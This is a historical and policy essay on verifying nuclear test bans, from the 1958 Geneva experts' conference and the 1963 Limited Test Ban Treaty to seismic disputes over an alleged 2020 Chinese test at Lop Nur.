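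The 2020 event may not have been an explosion. NORSAR found stronger P-waves than S-waves, as expected from an explosion, but it had a good recording from only one station, and earthquakes can look like that from a single direction. NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) lists ten known tests at Lop Nur in the 1990s, with magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5. Even the weakest shook the ground about 140 times as strongly as the 2020 event.

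*Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese institute JIIA, compares two statements the CTBTO made eleven days apart. On 6 February, Floyd said the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. On 17 February, he reported the two tiny, unexplained events, which came 12 seconds apart. The statements are compatible, but the first made it sound more certain that no test had taken place than the data justified.

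Better analysis of the same recordings may help a little. Kitov searched three days of the network's data from the region for signals that resembled those of earlier events. This method can detect sources about ten times weaker than routine processing can. The official bulletin listed one event in the area during those three days, and his search found 30. Most occurred at times of day that suggested mining and other industrial activity, and analysts had not yet checked them. A more sensitive search also finds many more harmless events that someone then has to explain.

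On 30 September 2026, the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). The explosion was in a tunnel, to imitate the kind of muffled nuclear test that the United States accuses China of conducting (Trevithick, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026).

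The accusations against Russia, which are likewise unconfirmed, also concern very low yields, according to the Arms Control Association.

The treaty provides for disputes like these. *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (2026), a speech to the UN's disarmament conference in Geneva, lists three further tools for explosions below 500 tonnes: confidence-building measures, formal requests for clarification, and on-site inspections. None is formally available until the treaty enters into force. The CTBTO is practising inspections in the meantime, and in November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in an exercise in Namibia, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

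An inspection at Lop Nur would have been difficult. The treaty limits an inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, the area of a circle about 36 kilometres across, but the network's estimated locations for the two events of 2020 are about 60 kilometres apart.

The Arms Control Association wants the nuclear powers to agree to voluntary checks at their old test sites without waiting for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty to take effect. This would help detect the smallest explosions, since the National Research Council estimated that instruments at a test site could detect one equivalent to about 5 tons of TNT. But a government would have to allow the instruments onto its site, and the 1963 treaty avoided the need for that kind of access.

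## The 1958 Geneva conference and the scientists' networks

In early 1958 American officials disagreed about whether anyone could monitor a test ban and whether the United States would benefit from one. President Eisenhower asked scientists about both. By late August, experts from eight countries had designed a worldwide monitoring network, and in October the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a treaty based on it. The experts' agreement broke down within months, largely because they had so little data on underground tests.

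### The advice Eisenhower received

Eisenhower had brought the President's Science Advisory Committee into the White House in late 1957, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Its chairman was James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The committee gave Eisenhower a source of advice on weapons outside the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which both wanted to keep testing.

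In January 1958 he ordered a study of what each side would lose under a ban and whether it could work. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had helped build the first atomic bombs, led a group that included members from the CIA, the Defense Department and the commission. According to the State Department's *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group*, the group thought a practical system could identify any test in the Soviet Union or China except some small underground ones. It would need about 70 stations in the two countries, inspectors with immediate access to suspicious sites, and occasional flights overhead. The CIA's member thought far fewer stations would deter cheating. The group could not agree whether a ban would help or hurt the United States militarily.

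Killian's committee considered that question at a three-day meeting in Puerto Rico in April. It concluded that a ban would keep the United States technically ahead for at least several years, and that the country could not otherwise hold its lead (President's Science Advisory Committee, 1959). The committee wanted an agreement as soon as possible after that summer's American tests.

Killian defended this advice at a meeting on 26 April, which Dulles (1958) described to the president in *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower*. His reasons went beyond seismology. The Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, and the committee feared it would propose a ban on missile tests too. If the United States moved quickly to limit nuclear tests, Moscow would find it harder to link the two.

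Admiral Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission predicted that the Soviets would whittle the 70 stations down to 50, then 25, then 10. Robert Lovett, a former defence secretary, expected an argument over how much inspection was enough, in which the world would see the Americans as obstructive. Both were largely right. Eisenhower's science advisers later gave the president a similar warning about who would be blamed if the talks failed, and Herter passed it on to Strauss's successor, McCone, in *Letter From Herter to McCone*.

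Two days after the meeting, Eisenhower wrote to Khrushchev proposing that scientists settle the practical questions before politicians negotiated. Khrushchev had earlier dismissed such talks as a way of delaying a ban, but he accepted in May, according to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*.

### Seven weeks in Geneva

The Conference of Experts met from 1 July to 21 August 1958. James Fisk, who led the 1961 review of detection for President Kennedy, headed a single Western team from the United States, Britain, France and Canada. The Americans chose their members to balance opinions on a test ban. The physicist Ernest Lawrence opposed a ban, and Robert Bacher moderately favoured one. Yevgeny Fedorov, a geophysicist, led the Soviet delegation. Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania also sent delegations, but the CIA's Herbert Scoville wrote in *Policing a Nuclear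 Test Ban* that these only read out papers the Soviets had apparently written.

The governments had asked how to detect violations of a ban, not whether to have one. The Soviets spent the first two days trying to get a promise that testing would stop if the conference succeeded. They then asked for a day's delay, presumably to get instructions, and dropped the demand.

After that the experts argued mostly about physics. The Soviets generally tried to make detection look easy, while the Americans stressed how hard it was. The Soviets calculated from theory how far away instruments could pick up the sound of an explosion. Three Western scientists then worked overnight on more than 200 recordings of real tests and showed that the true distances were much shorter, and the Soviets accepted the Western figures with small changes. On another occasion, the Soviet Nobel laureate Nikolai Semenov amused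 the Western scientists by suggesting that some measurements must be faulty because they contradicted his theories.

The need to detect underground tests determined the size of the network. To rule out an earthquake, the experts wanted at least five stations close enough to record clearly which way the ground first moved. For explosions as small as 1 kiloton, the Western team calculated that this would take about 650 stations worldwide, while the Soviets proposed 100. The Western team then suggested designing for 5 kilotons instead, for which it wanted 160 to 170 stations and the Soviets wanted 130. Shortly before the conference ended, the Soviets accepted the Western number. Soviet territory would have had 15 to 20 of the stations, each with at least 30 staff. The Soviets also accepted some inspections and, after weeks of resistance, foreign observers on Soviet aircraft collecting air samples.

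The experts concluded that this network, along with about ten ships, would have a good chance of identifying explosions down to 1 kiloton anywhere except underground. It would also identify at least 90 percent of earthquakes equivalent to a 5-kiloton underground test. That left 20 to 100 unexplained events a year, and inspectors would have to search 40 to 80 square miles for each one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*. The 90 percent was the share of earthquakes that analysts could rule out as tests, though people have sometimes taken it to mean the share of secret tests that the network would catch.

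Scoville reported that many American delegates arrived suspecting that Moscow wanted a ban it could secretly break. They changed their minds at the conference because the Soviets kept pressing for a system sensitive enough to detect 1-kiloton tests, which a government planning to cheat would be unlikely to want. He predicted that the Soviet Union would openly abandon a moratorium before it risked getting caught violating one, and it did openly abandon the moratorium in 1961.

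The experts had left some difficult matters to the diplomats. Burr and Montford point out that the report was ambiguous about who would staff the posts and how the control organisation would decide to send inspectors. When negotiations opened on 31 October, the Americans and British wanted international staff and majority votes, while the Soviets wanted control over what happened inside their borders.

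### Why the agreement fell apart

The experts had based their estimates for underground tests on a single 1.7-kiloton explosion in Nevada in 1957. In October 1958 the United States carried out seven more underground tests, five of which produced useful seismic recordings. In January 1959 American negotiators announced that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The National Academies estimated the difference at about a factor of two in yield.

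The Soviets refused to discuss the new data until November, when Fedorov and Fisk met again with new teams. Barth describes how they argued over the same five explosions and fitted different formulas to them:

American: *M* = 3.65 + log₁₀ *Y*

Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log₁₀ *Y*

*M* is the seismic magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons. The Soviets had left out the smaller explosions and readings from 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres away, which they considered unreliable. The Americans used all the data and accused the Soviets of distorting the numbers.

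The American formula gives a 1-kiloton test a magnitude of 3.65, and the Soviet formula gives it 4.2. Earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so the American formula leaves about 3.5 times as many earthquakes to rule out. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as strong as a 1-kiloton test. The Soviets estimated 7,400 at first and later 3,000. The 1958 conference had estimated 10,000. The two formulas agree at about 45 kilotons, so the argument was about small tests.

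The Soviets turned out to be closer to the truth on this point. The National Research Council puts the magnitude of a 1-kiloton test at about 4.05 in Nevada and 4.45 in Kazakhstan. Burr and Montford describe the American warning as mistaken. But in 1959 nobody had measured the difference between the two sites, so the American scientists had good reason to be cautious.

An American panel thought that better equipment could restore much of the network's lost capability. The State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* suggested adding unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart and using about 100 seismometers at each staffed post instead of 10. Muffled explosions were a more serious problem. Physicists at the RAND Corporation had worked out the theory of muffling at the suggestion of Edward Teller, the best-known scientific opponent of a ban. Their work included the 300-fold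 reduction that Fisk's panel assumed in 1961. Albert Latter, who had helped develop the theory, presented it in Geneva with Bethe, who supported a ban but thought the physics was right. A Soviet scientist replied that a cavity might even strengthen the signal. The Soviets were wrong about this, though Latter's figure also proved too high.

Fedorov asked why Latter, who had written a book with Teller against a test ban, had come: "To help us finish with the testing of weapons or to prevent that?" The meeting ended without agreement. Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, but the records contain no sign that either side argued in bad faith, and the American instructions did not tell the scientists to look for disagreements. The data were so sparse that honest people could read them the way their governments preferred.

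Killian had seen a way around this before the second meeting. In the spring of 1959, his *Memorandum From Killian to Eisenhower* suggested settling for a ban on atmospheric tests and extending it as detection improved. An atmospheric ban would need far fewer inspectors, or perhaps none. The experts' findings on atmospheric tests had caused little trouble since 1958, so they were still usable.

### How many inspections are enough

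Killian also told Eisenhower that no monitoring system would be perfect, and that one might at most make cheating costly and uncertain. That left open how uncertain cheating had to be. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven, but neither number came from a seismologist, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026).

An earlier American figure of 20 did have a rough technical basis. Burr and Montford explain that it came from inspecting a fifth of the unidentified events in the Soviet Union, which implies about 100 such events a year. Suppose a government hides five tests among those 100, and inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test when they visit one. With *n* inspections, the chance of catching at least one test is roughly

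1 − (1 − *n*/100)⁵.

Three inspections give about a 14 percent chance of exposure, seven about 30 percent and 20 about 67 percent. In practice, intelligence would help inspectors choose better sites, but evidence deep underground could be very hard to find. Even with perfect figures, seismologists could not tell whether a 14 or 30 percent risk of exposure was enough to deter Khrushchev.

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher, whose history of nuclear verification Daley draws on, argues that whether verification is "adequate" is always a political judgement. Technical evidence limits what people can reasonably believe, but they still have to decide how much risk to accept. Opponents of a ban could reject it if any possibility of a muffled test remained. Conservative Republican senators wanted a system that nobody could evade, which was impossible with the instruments of the time. Robert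 McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, thought the United States would be in more danger without a treaty than with one.

### Did the advice change policy?

The political scientist Emanuel Adler gives scientists and strategists a larger role. In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), he argues that an American "epistemic community" did much to create the practice of nuclear arms control. He means a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, ways of judging evidence and a policy aim. In his account, American experts developed the ideas, the US government chose those ideas as a basis for negotiation, and they then spread to the Soviet Union. His main case is the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, but the community he describes included members of Killian's committee.

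The test ban fits this only partly. Bethe wanted a ban and Latter opposed one, though they agreed about muffled explosions. Fedorov also wanted a ban but disagreed with Bethe about the seismology. Adler allows for some division, describing the community as several factions united against common rivals. But Teller and Lawrence were eminent physicists too, so expertise alone cannot explain why Eisenhower listened to Killian's committee instead of to them.

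Part of the explanation is that Eisenhower already wanted to hear the advice he was given. At the April meeting, Dulles said that unless the United States soon showed it was in favour of reducing arms, it might lose Japan, Germany and Britain over the next few years. He saw testing as the only area where it could realistically do so. On 10 July, nine days after the experts began work, Eisenhower told Dulles that they would probably have to take a political decision soon. *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles* (Greene, 1958) records that the president wanted the Atomic Energy Commission to add any tests it really needed to the series then under way. According to *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023), he decided to suspend testing on 18 August, three days before the conference ended.

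A moratorium had also appealed to Eisenhower in 1954, but he dropped the idea because he was reluctant to overrule the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1958 he had a respected committee that disputed the commission's judgement. At the meeting on 18 August, the deputy defence secretary, Donald Quarles, said that stopping tests would be a military disadvantage unless the political gains outweighed it. Killian answered that the American lead made stopping an advantage. The scientists made it easier for Eisenhower to act when his own officials objected, though they probably didn't give him the aim of stopping tests. It is hard to say how much easier they made it, because the Soviet halt and stronger protests over fallout had also changed his position since 1954.

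### Pugwash and the Soviet scientists

Scientists from the two sides also met outside official talks. In July 1957, after an appeal by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein, 22 of them gathered in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The Pugwash conferences have continued since. Participants attend as individuals, but Soviet scientists needed their government's permission to travel, so Western participants could expect their arguments to reach Moscow.

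At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed seismic stations, or "black boxes", that would run without staff and so remove the dispute over who worked at the posts. Within months the Soviet government offered to host three on its territory. The United States accepted the principle but wanted eight to ten. Khrushchev still distrusted Western experts and told the British ambassador that they were only employees of governments "seeking to introduce spies into USSR".

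Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that contacts like these did change Soviet policy, and that their influence depended on access to top leaders. Few people could reach a Soviet leader, but those who did could change policy quickly because few institutions could block it. American scientists could find a sympathetic official or senator much more easily, but then had to win over many others.

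Evangelista's best evidence on testing comes from 1986. That May, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near each country's main test site. By July, American seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan, within about 200 kilometres of the Soviet site. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Mikhail Gorbachev, helped obtain permission, although the Soviet military had always treated the area as secret.

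The objection about Eisenhower applies to Gorbachev too. He had stopped Soviet tests in August 1985, before the project existed, and foreign instruments helped him show that he meant it. But he could have stopped testing without letting Americans in, and it is hard to see who but the scientists would have organised their visit. The Americans' access was still limited, and when the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, they had to switch off their instruments during the explosions.

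The project did not produce a ban. American negotiators had wanted monitoring stations on Soviet soil since 1958, but by the time some were installed, the Reagan administration held that a complete ban would not be in US security interests for the time being. The United States therefore had reasons besides the difficulty of verification for not accepting a complete ban.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

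The dispute of 1959 at least made seismology a much larger field. Barth reports that the Defense Department increased funding for seismology research more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s. In 1976, on Sweden's initiative, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could share seismic data. Its members came from both sides of the Cold War and from neutral countries.

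The experts of 1958 had seven weeks and data from one underground explosion. The group, by contrast, ran worldwide trials in 1984 and 1991, in which stations sent real recordings to shared data centres, and began a third in 1995. Participants could therefore find out what a network detected by running one. Daley notes that the group spent two decades on concepts later used in the 1996 treaty's verification system. Its slow pace suited a period when no complete ban was close, but governments that wanted a quick agreement could not have waited for it.

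The group's mandate was to design a monitoring system, but governments kept for themselves the decision on whether it would be adequate for verifying a ban. Before the US Senate rejected the 1996 treaty in 1999, opponents argued that the network could still miss small or muffled tests.

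## The 1963 treaty and its price for the superpowers

The 1963 treaty exempted underground tests and so needed no inspections, which kept the argument about small and muffled underground tests from delaying it. The negotiators in Moscow finished in 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The exemption also let the United States and the Soviet Union keep most of what they wanted from testing.

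### What the parties gave up

The National Archives' *Treaty banning nuclear weapon tests in the atmosphere* states that the parties wanted to end the arms race. But the treaty limited only where they could test, and did not restrict their laboratories, fissile material or warheads.

The Soviet government emphasised this when China accused it of conceding too much in the treaty. It replied that the treaty did not stop it from testing underground or enlarging its stockpiles. *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* records a senator reading part of the reply aloud in the American ratification debate. The Soviets were defending themselves, but their description was accurate and applied equally to the United States.

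The ban covered explosions for engineering as well as weapons tests. The US Atomic Energy Commission had hoped to use nuclear explosives on public works such as a new Panama canal, which one White House adviser thought would take dozens or hundreds of explosions. According to Burr and Montford, the negotiators drafted an article on peaceful explosions but dropped it because Khrushchev thought people around the world would not understand it. Losing peaceful explosions was a setback for the commission but made no difference to American military strength.

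In Article I of the *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (Centre for International Law, 1963), each party also promised not to take part in anyone else's banned tests. *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (National Security Archive, 2013) reports that the State Department later worried that the Pentagon was breaking this promise by secretly monitoring French atmospheric tests.

The 1963 treaty required debris from underground tests to stay inside the testing country. A strict reading of this rule might have forced both superpowers to test less often or with smaller bombs, because their underground tests sometimes leaked radioactive gas and particles that drifted across borders. State Department officials considered the Soviet leaks "technical violations", but the two countries had what the National Security Archive calls a "gentlemen's agreement" not to criticise each other in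 public.

Leaving the treaty was also fairly easy. Kennedy's *Joint Statement by the Heads of Delegations* (1963) gives a text that required three months' notice. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, arrived in Moscow with a draft that allowed withdrawal if another country's nuclear explosions broke the ban, and Washington had China in mind. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, refused to mention explosions, possibly because that would suggest the Americans were pressing Moscow to do something about the Chinese bomb. They agreed instead to allow withdrawal over "extraordinary events" that were related to the treaty's subject and endangered a country's supreme interests. The White House believed the Senate would reject a treaty without such a clause.

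### The four safeguards

The Joint Chiefs of Staff could probably have sunk the treaty by opposing it in the Senate. They agreed to support it on four conditions: the aggressive underground testing programme and strong weapons laboratories that Kennedy promised them, readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and better monitoring of other countries' nuclear activities. Carl Kaysen, who worked on the treaty at the White House, later said that the Chiefs had charged a "high price".

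The readiness programme alone cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion, or about $50 million to $100 million a year over thirty years. The Atomic Energy Commission and its successors kept ships, aircraft, laboratories and a dedicated staff available for atmospheric tests in the Pacific that never took place, until Congress ended the programme in 1993. Underground tests were also more expensive than tests in the open. The United States therefore lost little military capability under the treaty, but the treaty was not cheap.

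The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963) concluded that a ban sparing underground tests would be "militarily disadvantageous" and could be justified only by overriding nonmilitary reasons. Less than four weeks later, the Chiefs accepted the signed treaty. Their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12* explained that they had deliberately set aside their earlier positions and judged this treaty afresh. They still saw military disadvantages, but thought the treaty would deepen the split between Moscow and Beijing and help stabilise international politics.

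The military facts can hardly have changed much in that time. But on 9 July, when the Chiefs' chairman, Maxwell Taylor, questioned the value of an atmospheric ban, President Kennedy had told him the issue was settled. The Chiefs could no longer expect to change his mind, so it made sense for them to ask for things they wanted anyway. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force on 10 October, according to NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty* (1963).

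### Whether a ban would hurt the United States

American officials had disagreed for years about how much a ban would harm the country's military position, partly because they were discussing different bans. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought even a complete ban would probably help the United States. In the summer of 1962 he told Kennedy that the country was already ahead in getting high yields from small weapons. A complete ban would slow further progress on both sides. A ban limited to the atmosphere would let the United States continue testing underground without worrying that the Soviets were secretly doing the same.

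John McCone, who had moved from the Atomic Energy Commission to run the CIA, thought a complete ban would leave the United States at a disadvantage. He pointed out in *Comments on Conclusions of the White Papers (Draft) on Nuclear Testing Problems* (McCone, 1963) that the Soviets led in weapons of 13 to 100 megatons and would keep that lead if testing stopped. The last American test series had shown how to make warheads three to five times as powerful without making them heavier, but a ban would prevent the United States from finishing that work. The Soviets were also putting their missiles in hardened silos, which would be harder to destroy with the smaller American warheads.

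A calculation by James Fisk's panel, which had studied the effects of a ban in 1961, helps show how much this would matter. The panel estimated how many extra weapons would make up for a lower yield in an attack on hard or mobile targets. Its figures roughly follow the rule that the area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its yield:

equivalent increase in weapons ≈ (increase in yield)^(2/3).

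By this rule, tripling the yield is equivalent to having about twice as many weapons, and multiplying it by five is equivalent to having about three times as many. The improvement McCone wanted would therefore have been like doubling or tripling the number of American missiles. That is a large gain, but he also expected the United States to have three or four times as many missiles as the Soviet Union. Fisk's panel added that higher yields were a poor substitute for numbers, since a smaller force would be less likely to survive a Soviet attack.

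McCone's draft dealt with a ban that left only laboratory work and secret tests too small to detect. He had less reason to oppose the treaty that Kennedy signed, since in January 1959 he had proposed banning atmospheric tests and continuing to test underground. Secretary of State Dulles told him this was politically impossible because it would let the Soviets break off the talks and blame the United States.

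The Joint Chiefs' best-known objection was also to a complete ban. In April 1963 they argued that the United States could achieve or keep superiority in every area of nuclear weapons technology only by testing "in all environments" (*Nuclear Test Ban Issue*, 1963). They noted that the Soviets had tested 34 large devices in their last series alone. Superiority in every area is a very high standard, since a country can be well defended without it.

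In their July memorandum, the Chiefs did consider a ban that allowed underground tests, and they saw real disadvantages in it. The United States would be unable to test very large weapons, or to check how its missile silos would withstand a nearby explosion and its electromagnetic pulse. Missile defences would also be harder to develop. The Chiefs thought the Soviet Union would lose less, since it had probably learned much of this from its own recent tests. But the United States had more experience of testing underground, and the Chiefs considered this treaty less risky than a complete ban.

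The Americans led in light, efficient weapons and underground testing, and the Soviets led in very large bombs. Each government could give more weight to the areas where it was strong, so a gap in weapon designs was easier to accept than the gap in stocks that had blocked the fissile cutoff.

### Three cases: no ban, a ban both keep, and a ban one side evades

Fisk's panel had compared three cases in its final chapter. In the first, both countries tested without limits, and in the second, both stopped completely. In the third, the United States stopped and the Soviet Union cheated as much as was technically possible under the monitoring network then being negotiated. The panel assumed that the Soviet Union could then conduct muffled underground tests of up to 50 kilotons and tests in space of up to 200 kilotons. It considered this third case the worst risk the United States could run, not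 a prediction.

| Case | Long-range weapons | Battlefield weapons |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | Both sides eventually get comparable yields from warheads of the same weight | Both sides probably reach similar designs in time |
| Both sides keep a complete ban | The United States starts slightly ahead, and both can still deter an attack | Both sides make substantial improvements in the laboratory |
| The Soviet Union evades a complete ban | The Soviet Union gets better at destroying American missiles before launch | The Soviet Union gains an advantage |

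The panel thought that even the third case might not be a disaster. Existing warheads could destroy cities so thoroughly that larger ones would add little. The main loss would be the very light warheads that might make American missiles more mobile and so harder to hit. Whether this mattered depended on how close the United States was to losing its ability to retaliate, and the panel's members disagreed about that.

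Cheating would matter more for battlefield weapons. With secret tests of only 1 kiloton, the Soviets could develop all the designs the panel could foresee up to about 20 to 50 kilotons, while the Americans could improve theirs only through calculations and laboratory experiments. But the United States would have a large stock of fissile material by the late 1960s, so it could accept less efficient weapons. The panel did not agree on how serious the disadvantage would be.

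One member, General Herbert Loper of the Defense Department, refused to endorse this chapter. He argued that higher yields would provide a margin of safety, because the United States did not know how much of its force would survive an attack. He also thought it would be wasteful to rely on large stocks of material instead of better weapons. Loper accepted that the two countries might end up with equivalent technology either without a ban or with one that both kept, but his main fear was a ban that only one of them kept.

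The 1963 treaty removed most of that risk. Nearly all the useful cheating under a complete ban would have happened underground, where the treaty let both countries test openly. The Chiefs still worried about an occasional secret explosion at high altitude over the southern oceans, under water or far out in space. They also thought the United States would find it hard to respond. Its experts would have to agree that a violation had occurred, and then the government would have to convince other countries of the violation and that it was serious enough to justify leaving the treaty.

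A complete ban also had a drawback that would grow over time, even if nobody cheated. The panel warned that after ten or more years without nuclear explosions, designers might doubt whether their weapons would work, especially once experienced staff had left. Underground tests avoided this problem.

McNamara went further when he told the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, that the treaty would leave the United States with nuclear technology the Soviets could never obtain. That is hard to reconcile with the analysis of the panel, which had expected the two countries' weapons to end up equally advanced under a ban on atmospheric tests alone, just as they would with no limits at all. McNamara was trying to reassure an annoyed ally and probably overstated the advantage.

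### What the treaty cost the Soviet Union

The evidence on Soviet thinking is weaker, because most of it comes from American officials' guesses and from remarks Soviet diplomats made to them. In September 1961, just after the Soviet Union resumed testing, a Soviet diplomat at the UN complained that the Americans had tested more than 100 times and his country only 70. The American total was closer to 200. The US ambassador in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, thought the Soviets wanted more sophisticated warheads that would get the same effect from less fissile material.

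A ban at that point would have required them to give up a lot. In November 1961, weeks after setting off the largest bomb in history, the Soviet government proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It wanted each side to check compliance with its own equipment, as in the later treaty. But it also wanted an indefinite halt to underground tests while the parties worked out a control system. The Americans and British refused. In August 1962 they offered a treaty without the underground halt, and the Soviets refused.

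When Khrushchev accepted the partial ban in July 1963, his main concession was to let the Americans continue testing underground, where they had more experience. The Soviet Union could test underground too. The United States gave up its demand for inspections on Soviet territory, which it had wanted partly to gather intelligence.

Both countries had also just finished very large test series. In late 1961, American and British experts thought the United States was still ahead overall, but that the Soviets might overtake it in two or three years if the Americans did not resume atmospheric tests. Kennedy resumed them in April 1962. By the summer of 1963, each side had atmospheric test results it had lacked two years earlier, so it gave up less by ending such tests. This helps explain why the treaty came after the worst years of fallout, although relations between the two governments had also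 improved since the Cuban missile crisis.

On 30 July 1963, after the negotiators had agreed on the text, the CIA gave the Joint Chiefs its view of Soviet motives. It thought Khrushchev wanted calmer relations in Europe, which could allow him to cut military spending. It also thought he wanted to slow the spread of nuclear weapons and put pressure on China.

### Keeping other countries out

Well before 1963, the superpowers saw a test ban as a way to stop other countries from getting the bomb. In the mid-1950s Soviet diplomats argued that a ban would hinder countries without the bomb, because they could not develop one without testing. In March 1958 Philip Farley of the State Department thought the Soviets probably considered a ban "a relatively cheap way" to stop or at least inhibit such countries. That December Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that American officials also believed the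 Soviets feared a nuclear-armed West Germany or China, but were much less concerned about France, which could not afford a large stockpile.

Kennedy was very worried that many more countries would get nuclear weapons. In March 1963 he told reporters that the United States might face a world with "15 or 20 or 25" nuclear states in the 1970s. His intelligence agencies were less alarmed. That June, the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963) identified eight more countries that could build usable weapons within ten years. Even if all eight had done so, there would have been only 12 nuclear states, including the four that had already tested.

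Of the eight, the agencies thought only China had started a weapons programme. They expected Israel to try to produce a weapon unless outside pressure deterred it. Canada, Sweden, West Germany, India, Italy and Japan had the resources but had kept to peaceful work. Canada would need only a year or two to explode a first device after deciding to go ahead, while Italy and Japan would need five or six. A minimal programme would cost about $140 million to $180 million up to the first explosion.

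The agencies thought a complete test ban would seriously limit any of these countries that signed it. A ban on atmospheric tests alone would be weaker, since a country could still test underground. Underground tests would be slower and more expensive, and the country's scientists would learn less from each explosion. The CIA estimate called underground testing "one road, albeit a bumpy one" to a weapon. But the agencies expected any test ban to discourage new programmes politically.

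Other advisers expected even less. Fisk's panel had noted in 1961 that a newcomer's main difficulty was getting fissile material, not testing, and that being restricted to underground tests would not greatly hinder even a country developing fairly advanced fission weapons. The panel thought most of the likely candidates could probably build a simple bomb without any test, though it would be too heavy for the aircraft they had. The intelligence agencies doubted that a country would stockpile an untested design of its own unless it was under unusual pressure.

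In February 1963 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told the government that a ban would not be a significant obstacle to new nuclear states, but it thought a ban would improve the chances of other measures that might stop them. McNamara told Kennedy that even a complete ban was necessary but not sufficient for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. When senior officials discussed an atmospheric ban in 1962, some doubted that it would stop anybody from building a bomb but thought it was worth trying.

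Atomic Archive's summary, *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, lists India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa among the signatories. All four later built nuclear weapons. The treaty may have delayed their programmes or made them more expensive, but the sceptics were right that signatories could still develop nuclear weapons.

### China and West Germany

Kennedy told the National Security Council in January 1963 that the "primary purpose" of the test ban talks was to halt or delay the Chinese bomb, and that a treaty without China would not mean very much (Burr and Richelson 2000, *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*). Harriman suggested a bargain in which the United States would restrain West Germany and the two superpowers would together compel China to stop, if necessary by threatening to destroy its nuclear plants.

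Soviet officials did not take this up. In May 1963 McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, proposed a private exchange of views on China to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin complained instead about an American plan for a NATO missile fleet, which would give West Germany and other allies a say in using nuclear weapons. The Americans thought the fleet would satisfy the Germans without giving them a bomb of their own, but the Soviets feared it would bring West Germany closer to having one.

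Kennedy considered giving up the fleet in return for Soviet help, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected because the allies were so deeply involved. In July Kennedy told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev played down the danger, saying that China would become "more restrained" once it had nuclear weapons, because countries without them always shouted loudest. He also said he could not agree to isolate China while France refused to join the ban.

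Khrushchev may still have been concerned about a Chinese bomb. His government had cut off aid to the Chinese nuclear programme, and a Chinese delegation had been in Moscow for bitter talks that month. Whatever he thought privately, he could hardly discuss attacking another Communist country with the Americans. Harriman believed Khrushchev wanted the treaty to isolate China politically. At a reception that month, Gromyko's wife told the American ambassador that the treaty would let Moscow "call [Beijing] to account" when China held its first test.

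The US government evidently did not expect the treaty to stop China either. On 31 July, six days after the negotiators agreed on the text, an assistant defence secretary asked the Joint Chiefs to plan a conventional attack on Chinese nuclear plants.

The Soviet Union's interest in West Germany was probably greater, but the treaty did little directly to restrict that country. West Germany had already promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, and the treaty did not forbid the NATO fleet or the transfer of finished weapons to an ally. The CIA concluded in its estimate that Moscow wanted to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, but not strongly enough to make major policy changes. If so, the Soviets would accept a measure against new nuclear powers as long as they had to give up little for it.

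### Why the superpowers accepted it

The superpowers seem to have wanted a test ban partly to hinder newcomers, but they agreed to the 1963 treaty, which still allowed underground tests, because it restricted their own testing little. A complete ban would have done more to hinder newcomers, as the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had pointed out in 1959 when he opposed exempting underground tests.

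Comparing the two bans doesn't isolate the effect of how much the superpowers had to give up, because only a complete ban required inspections. If the Soviet Union had accepted enough inspectors, Kennedy might have signed a complete ban, although the Joint Chiefs' demand for superiority in every area suggests that he would have had trouble getting it through the Senate. Having to give up little also can't explain why the two governments wanted an agreement at all. Kennedy cared a great deal about keeping more countries from getting nuclear weapons, and both he and Khrushchev wanted to answer the protests over fallout.

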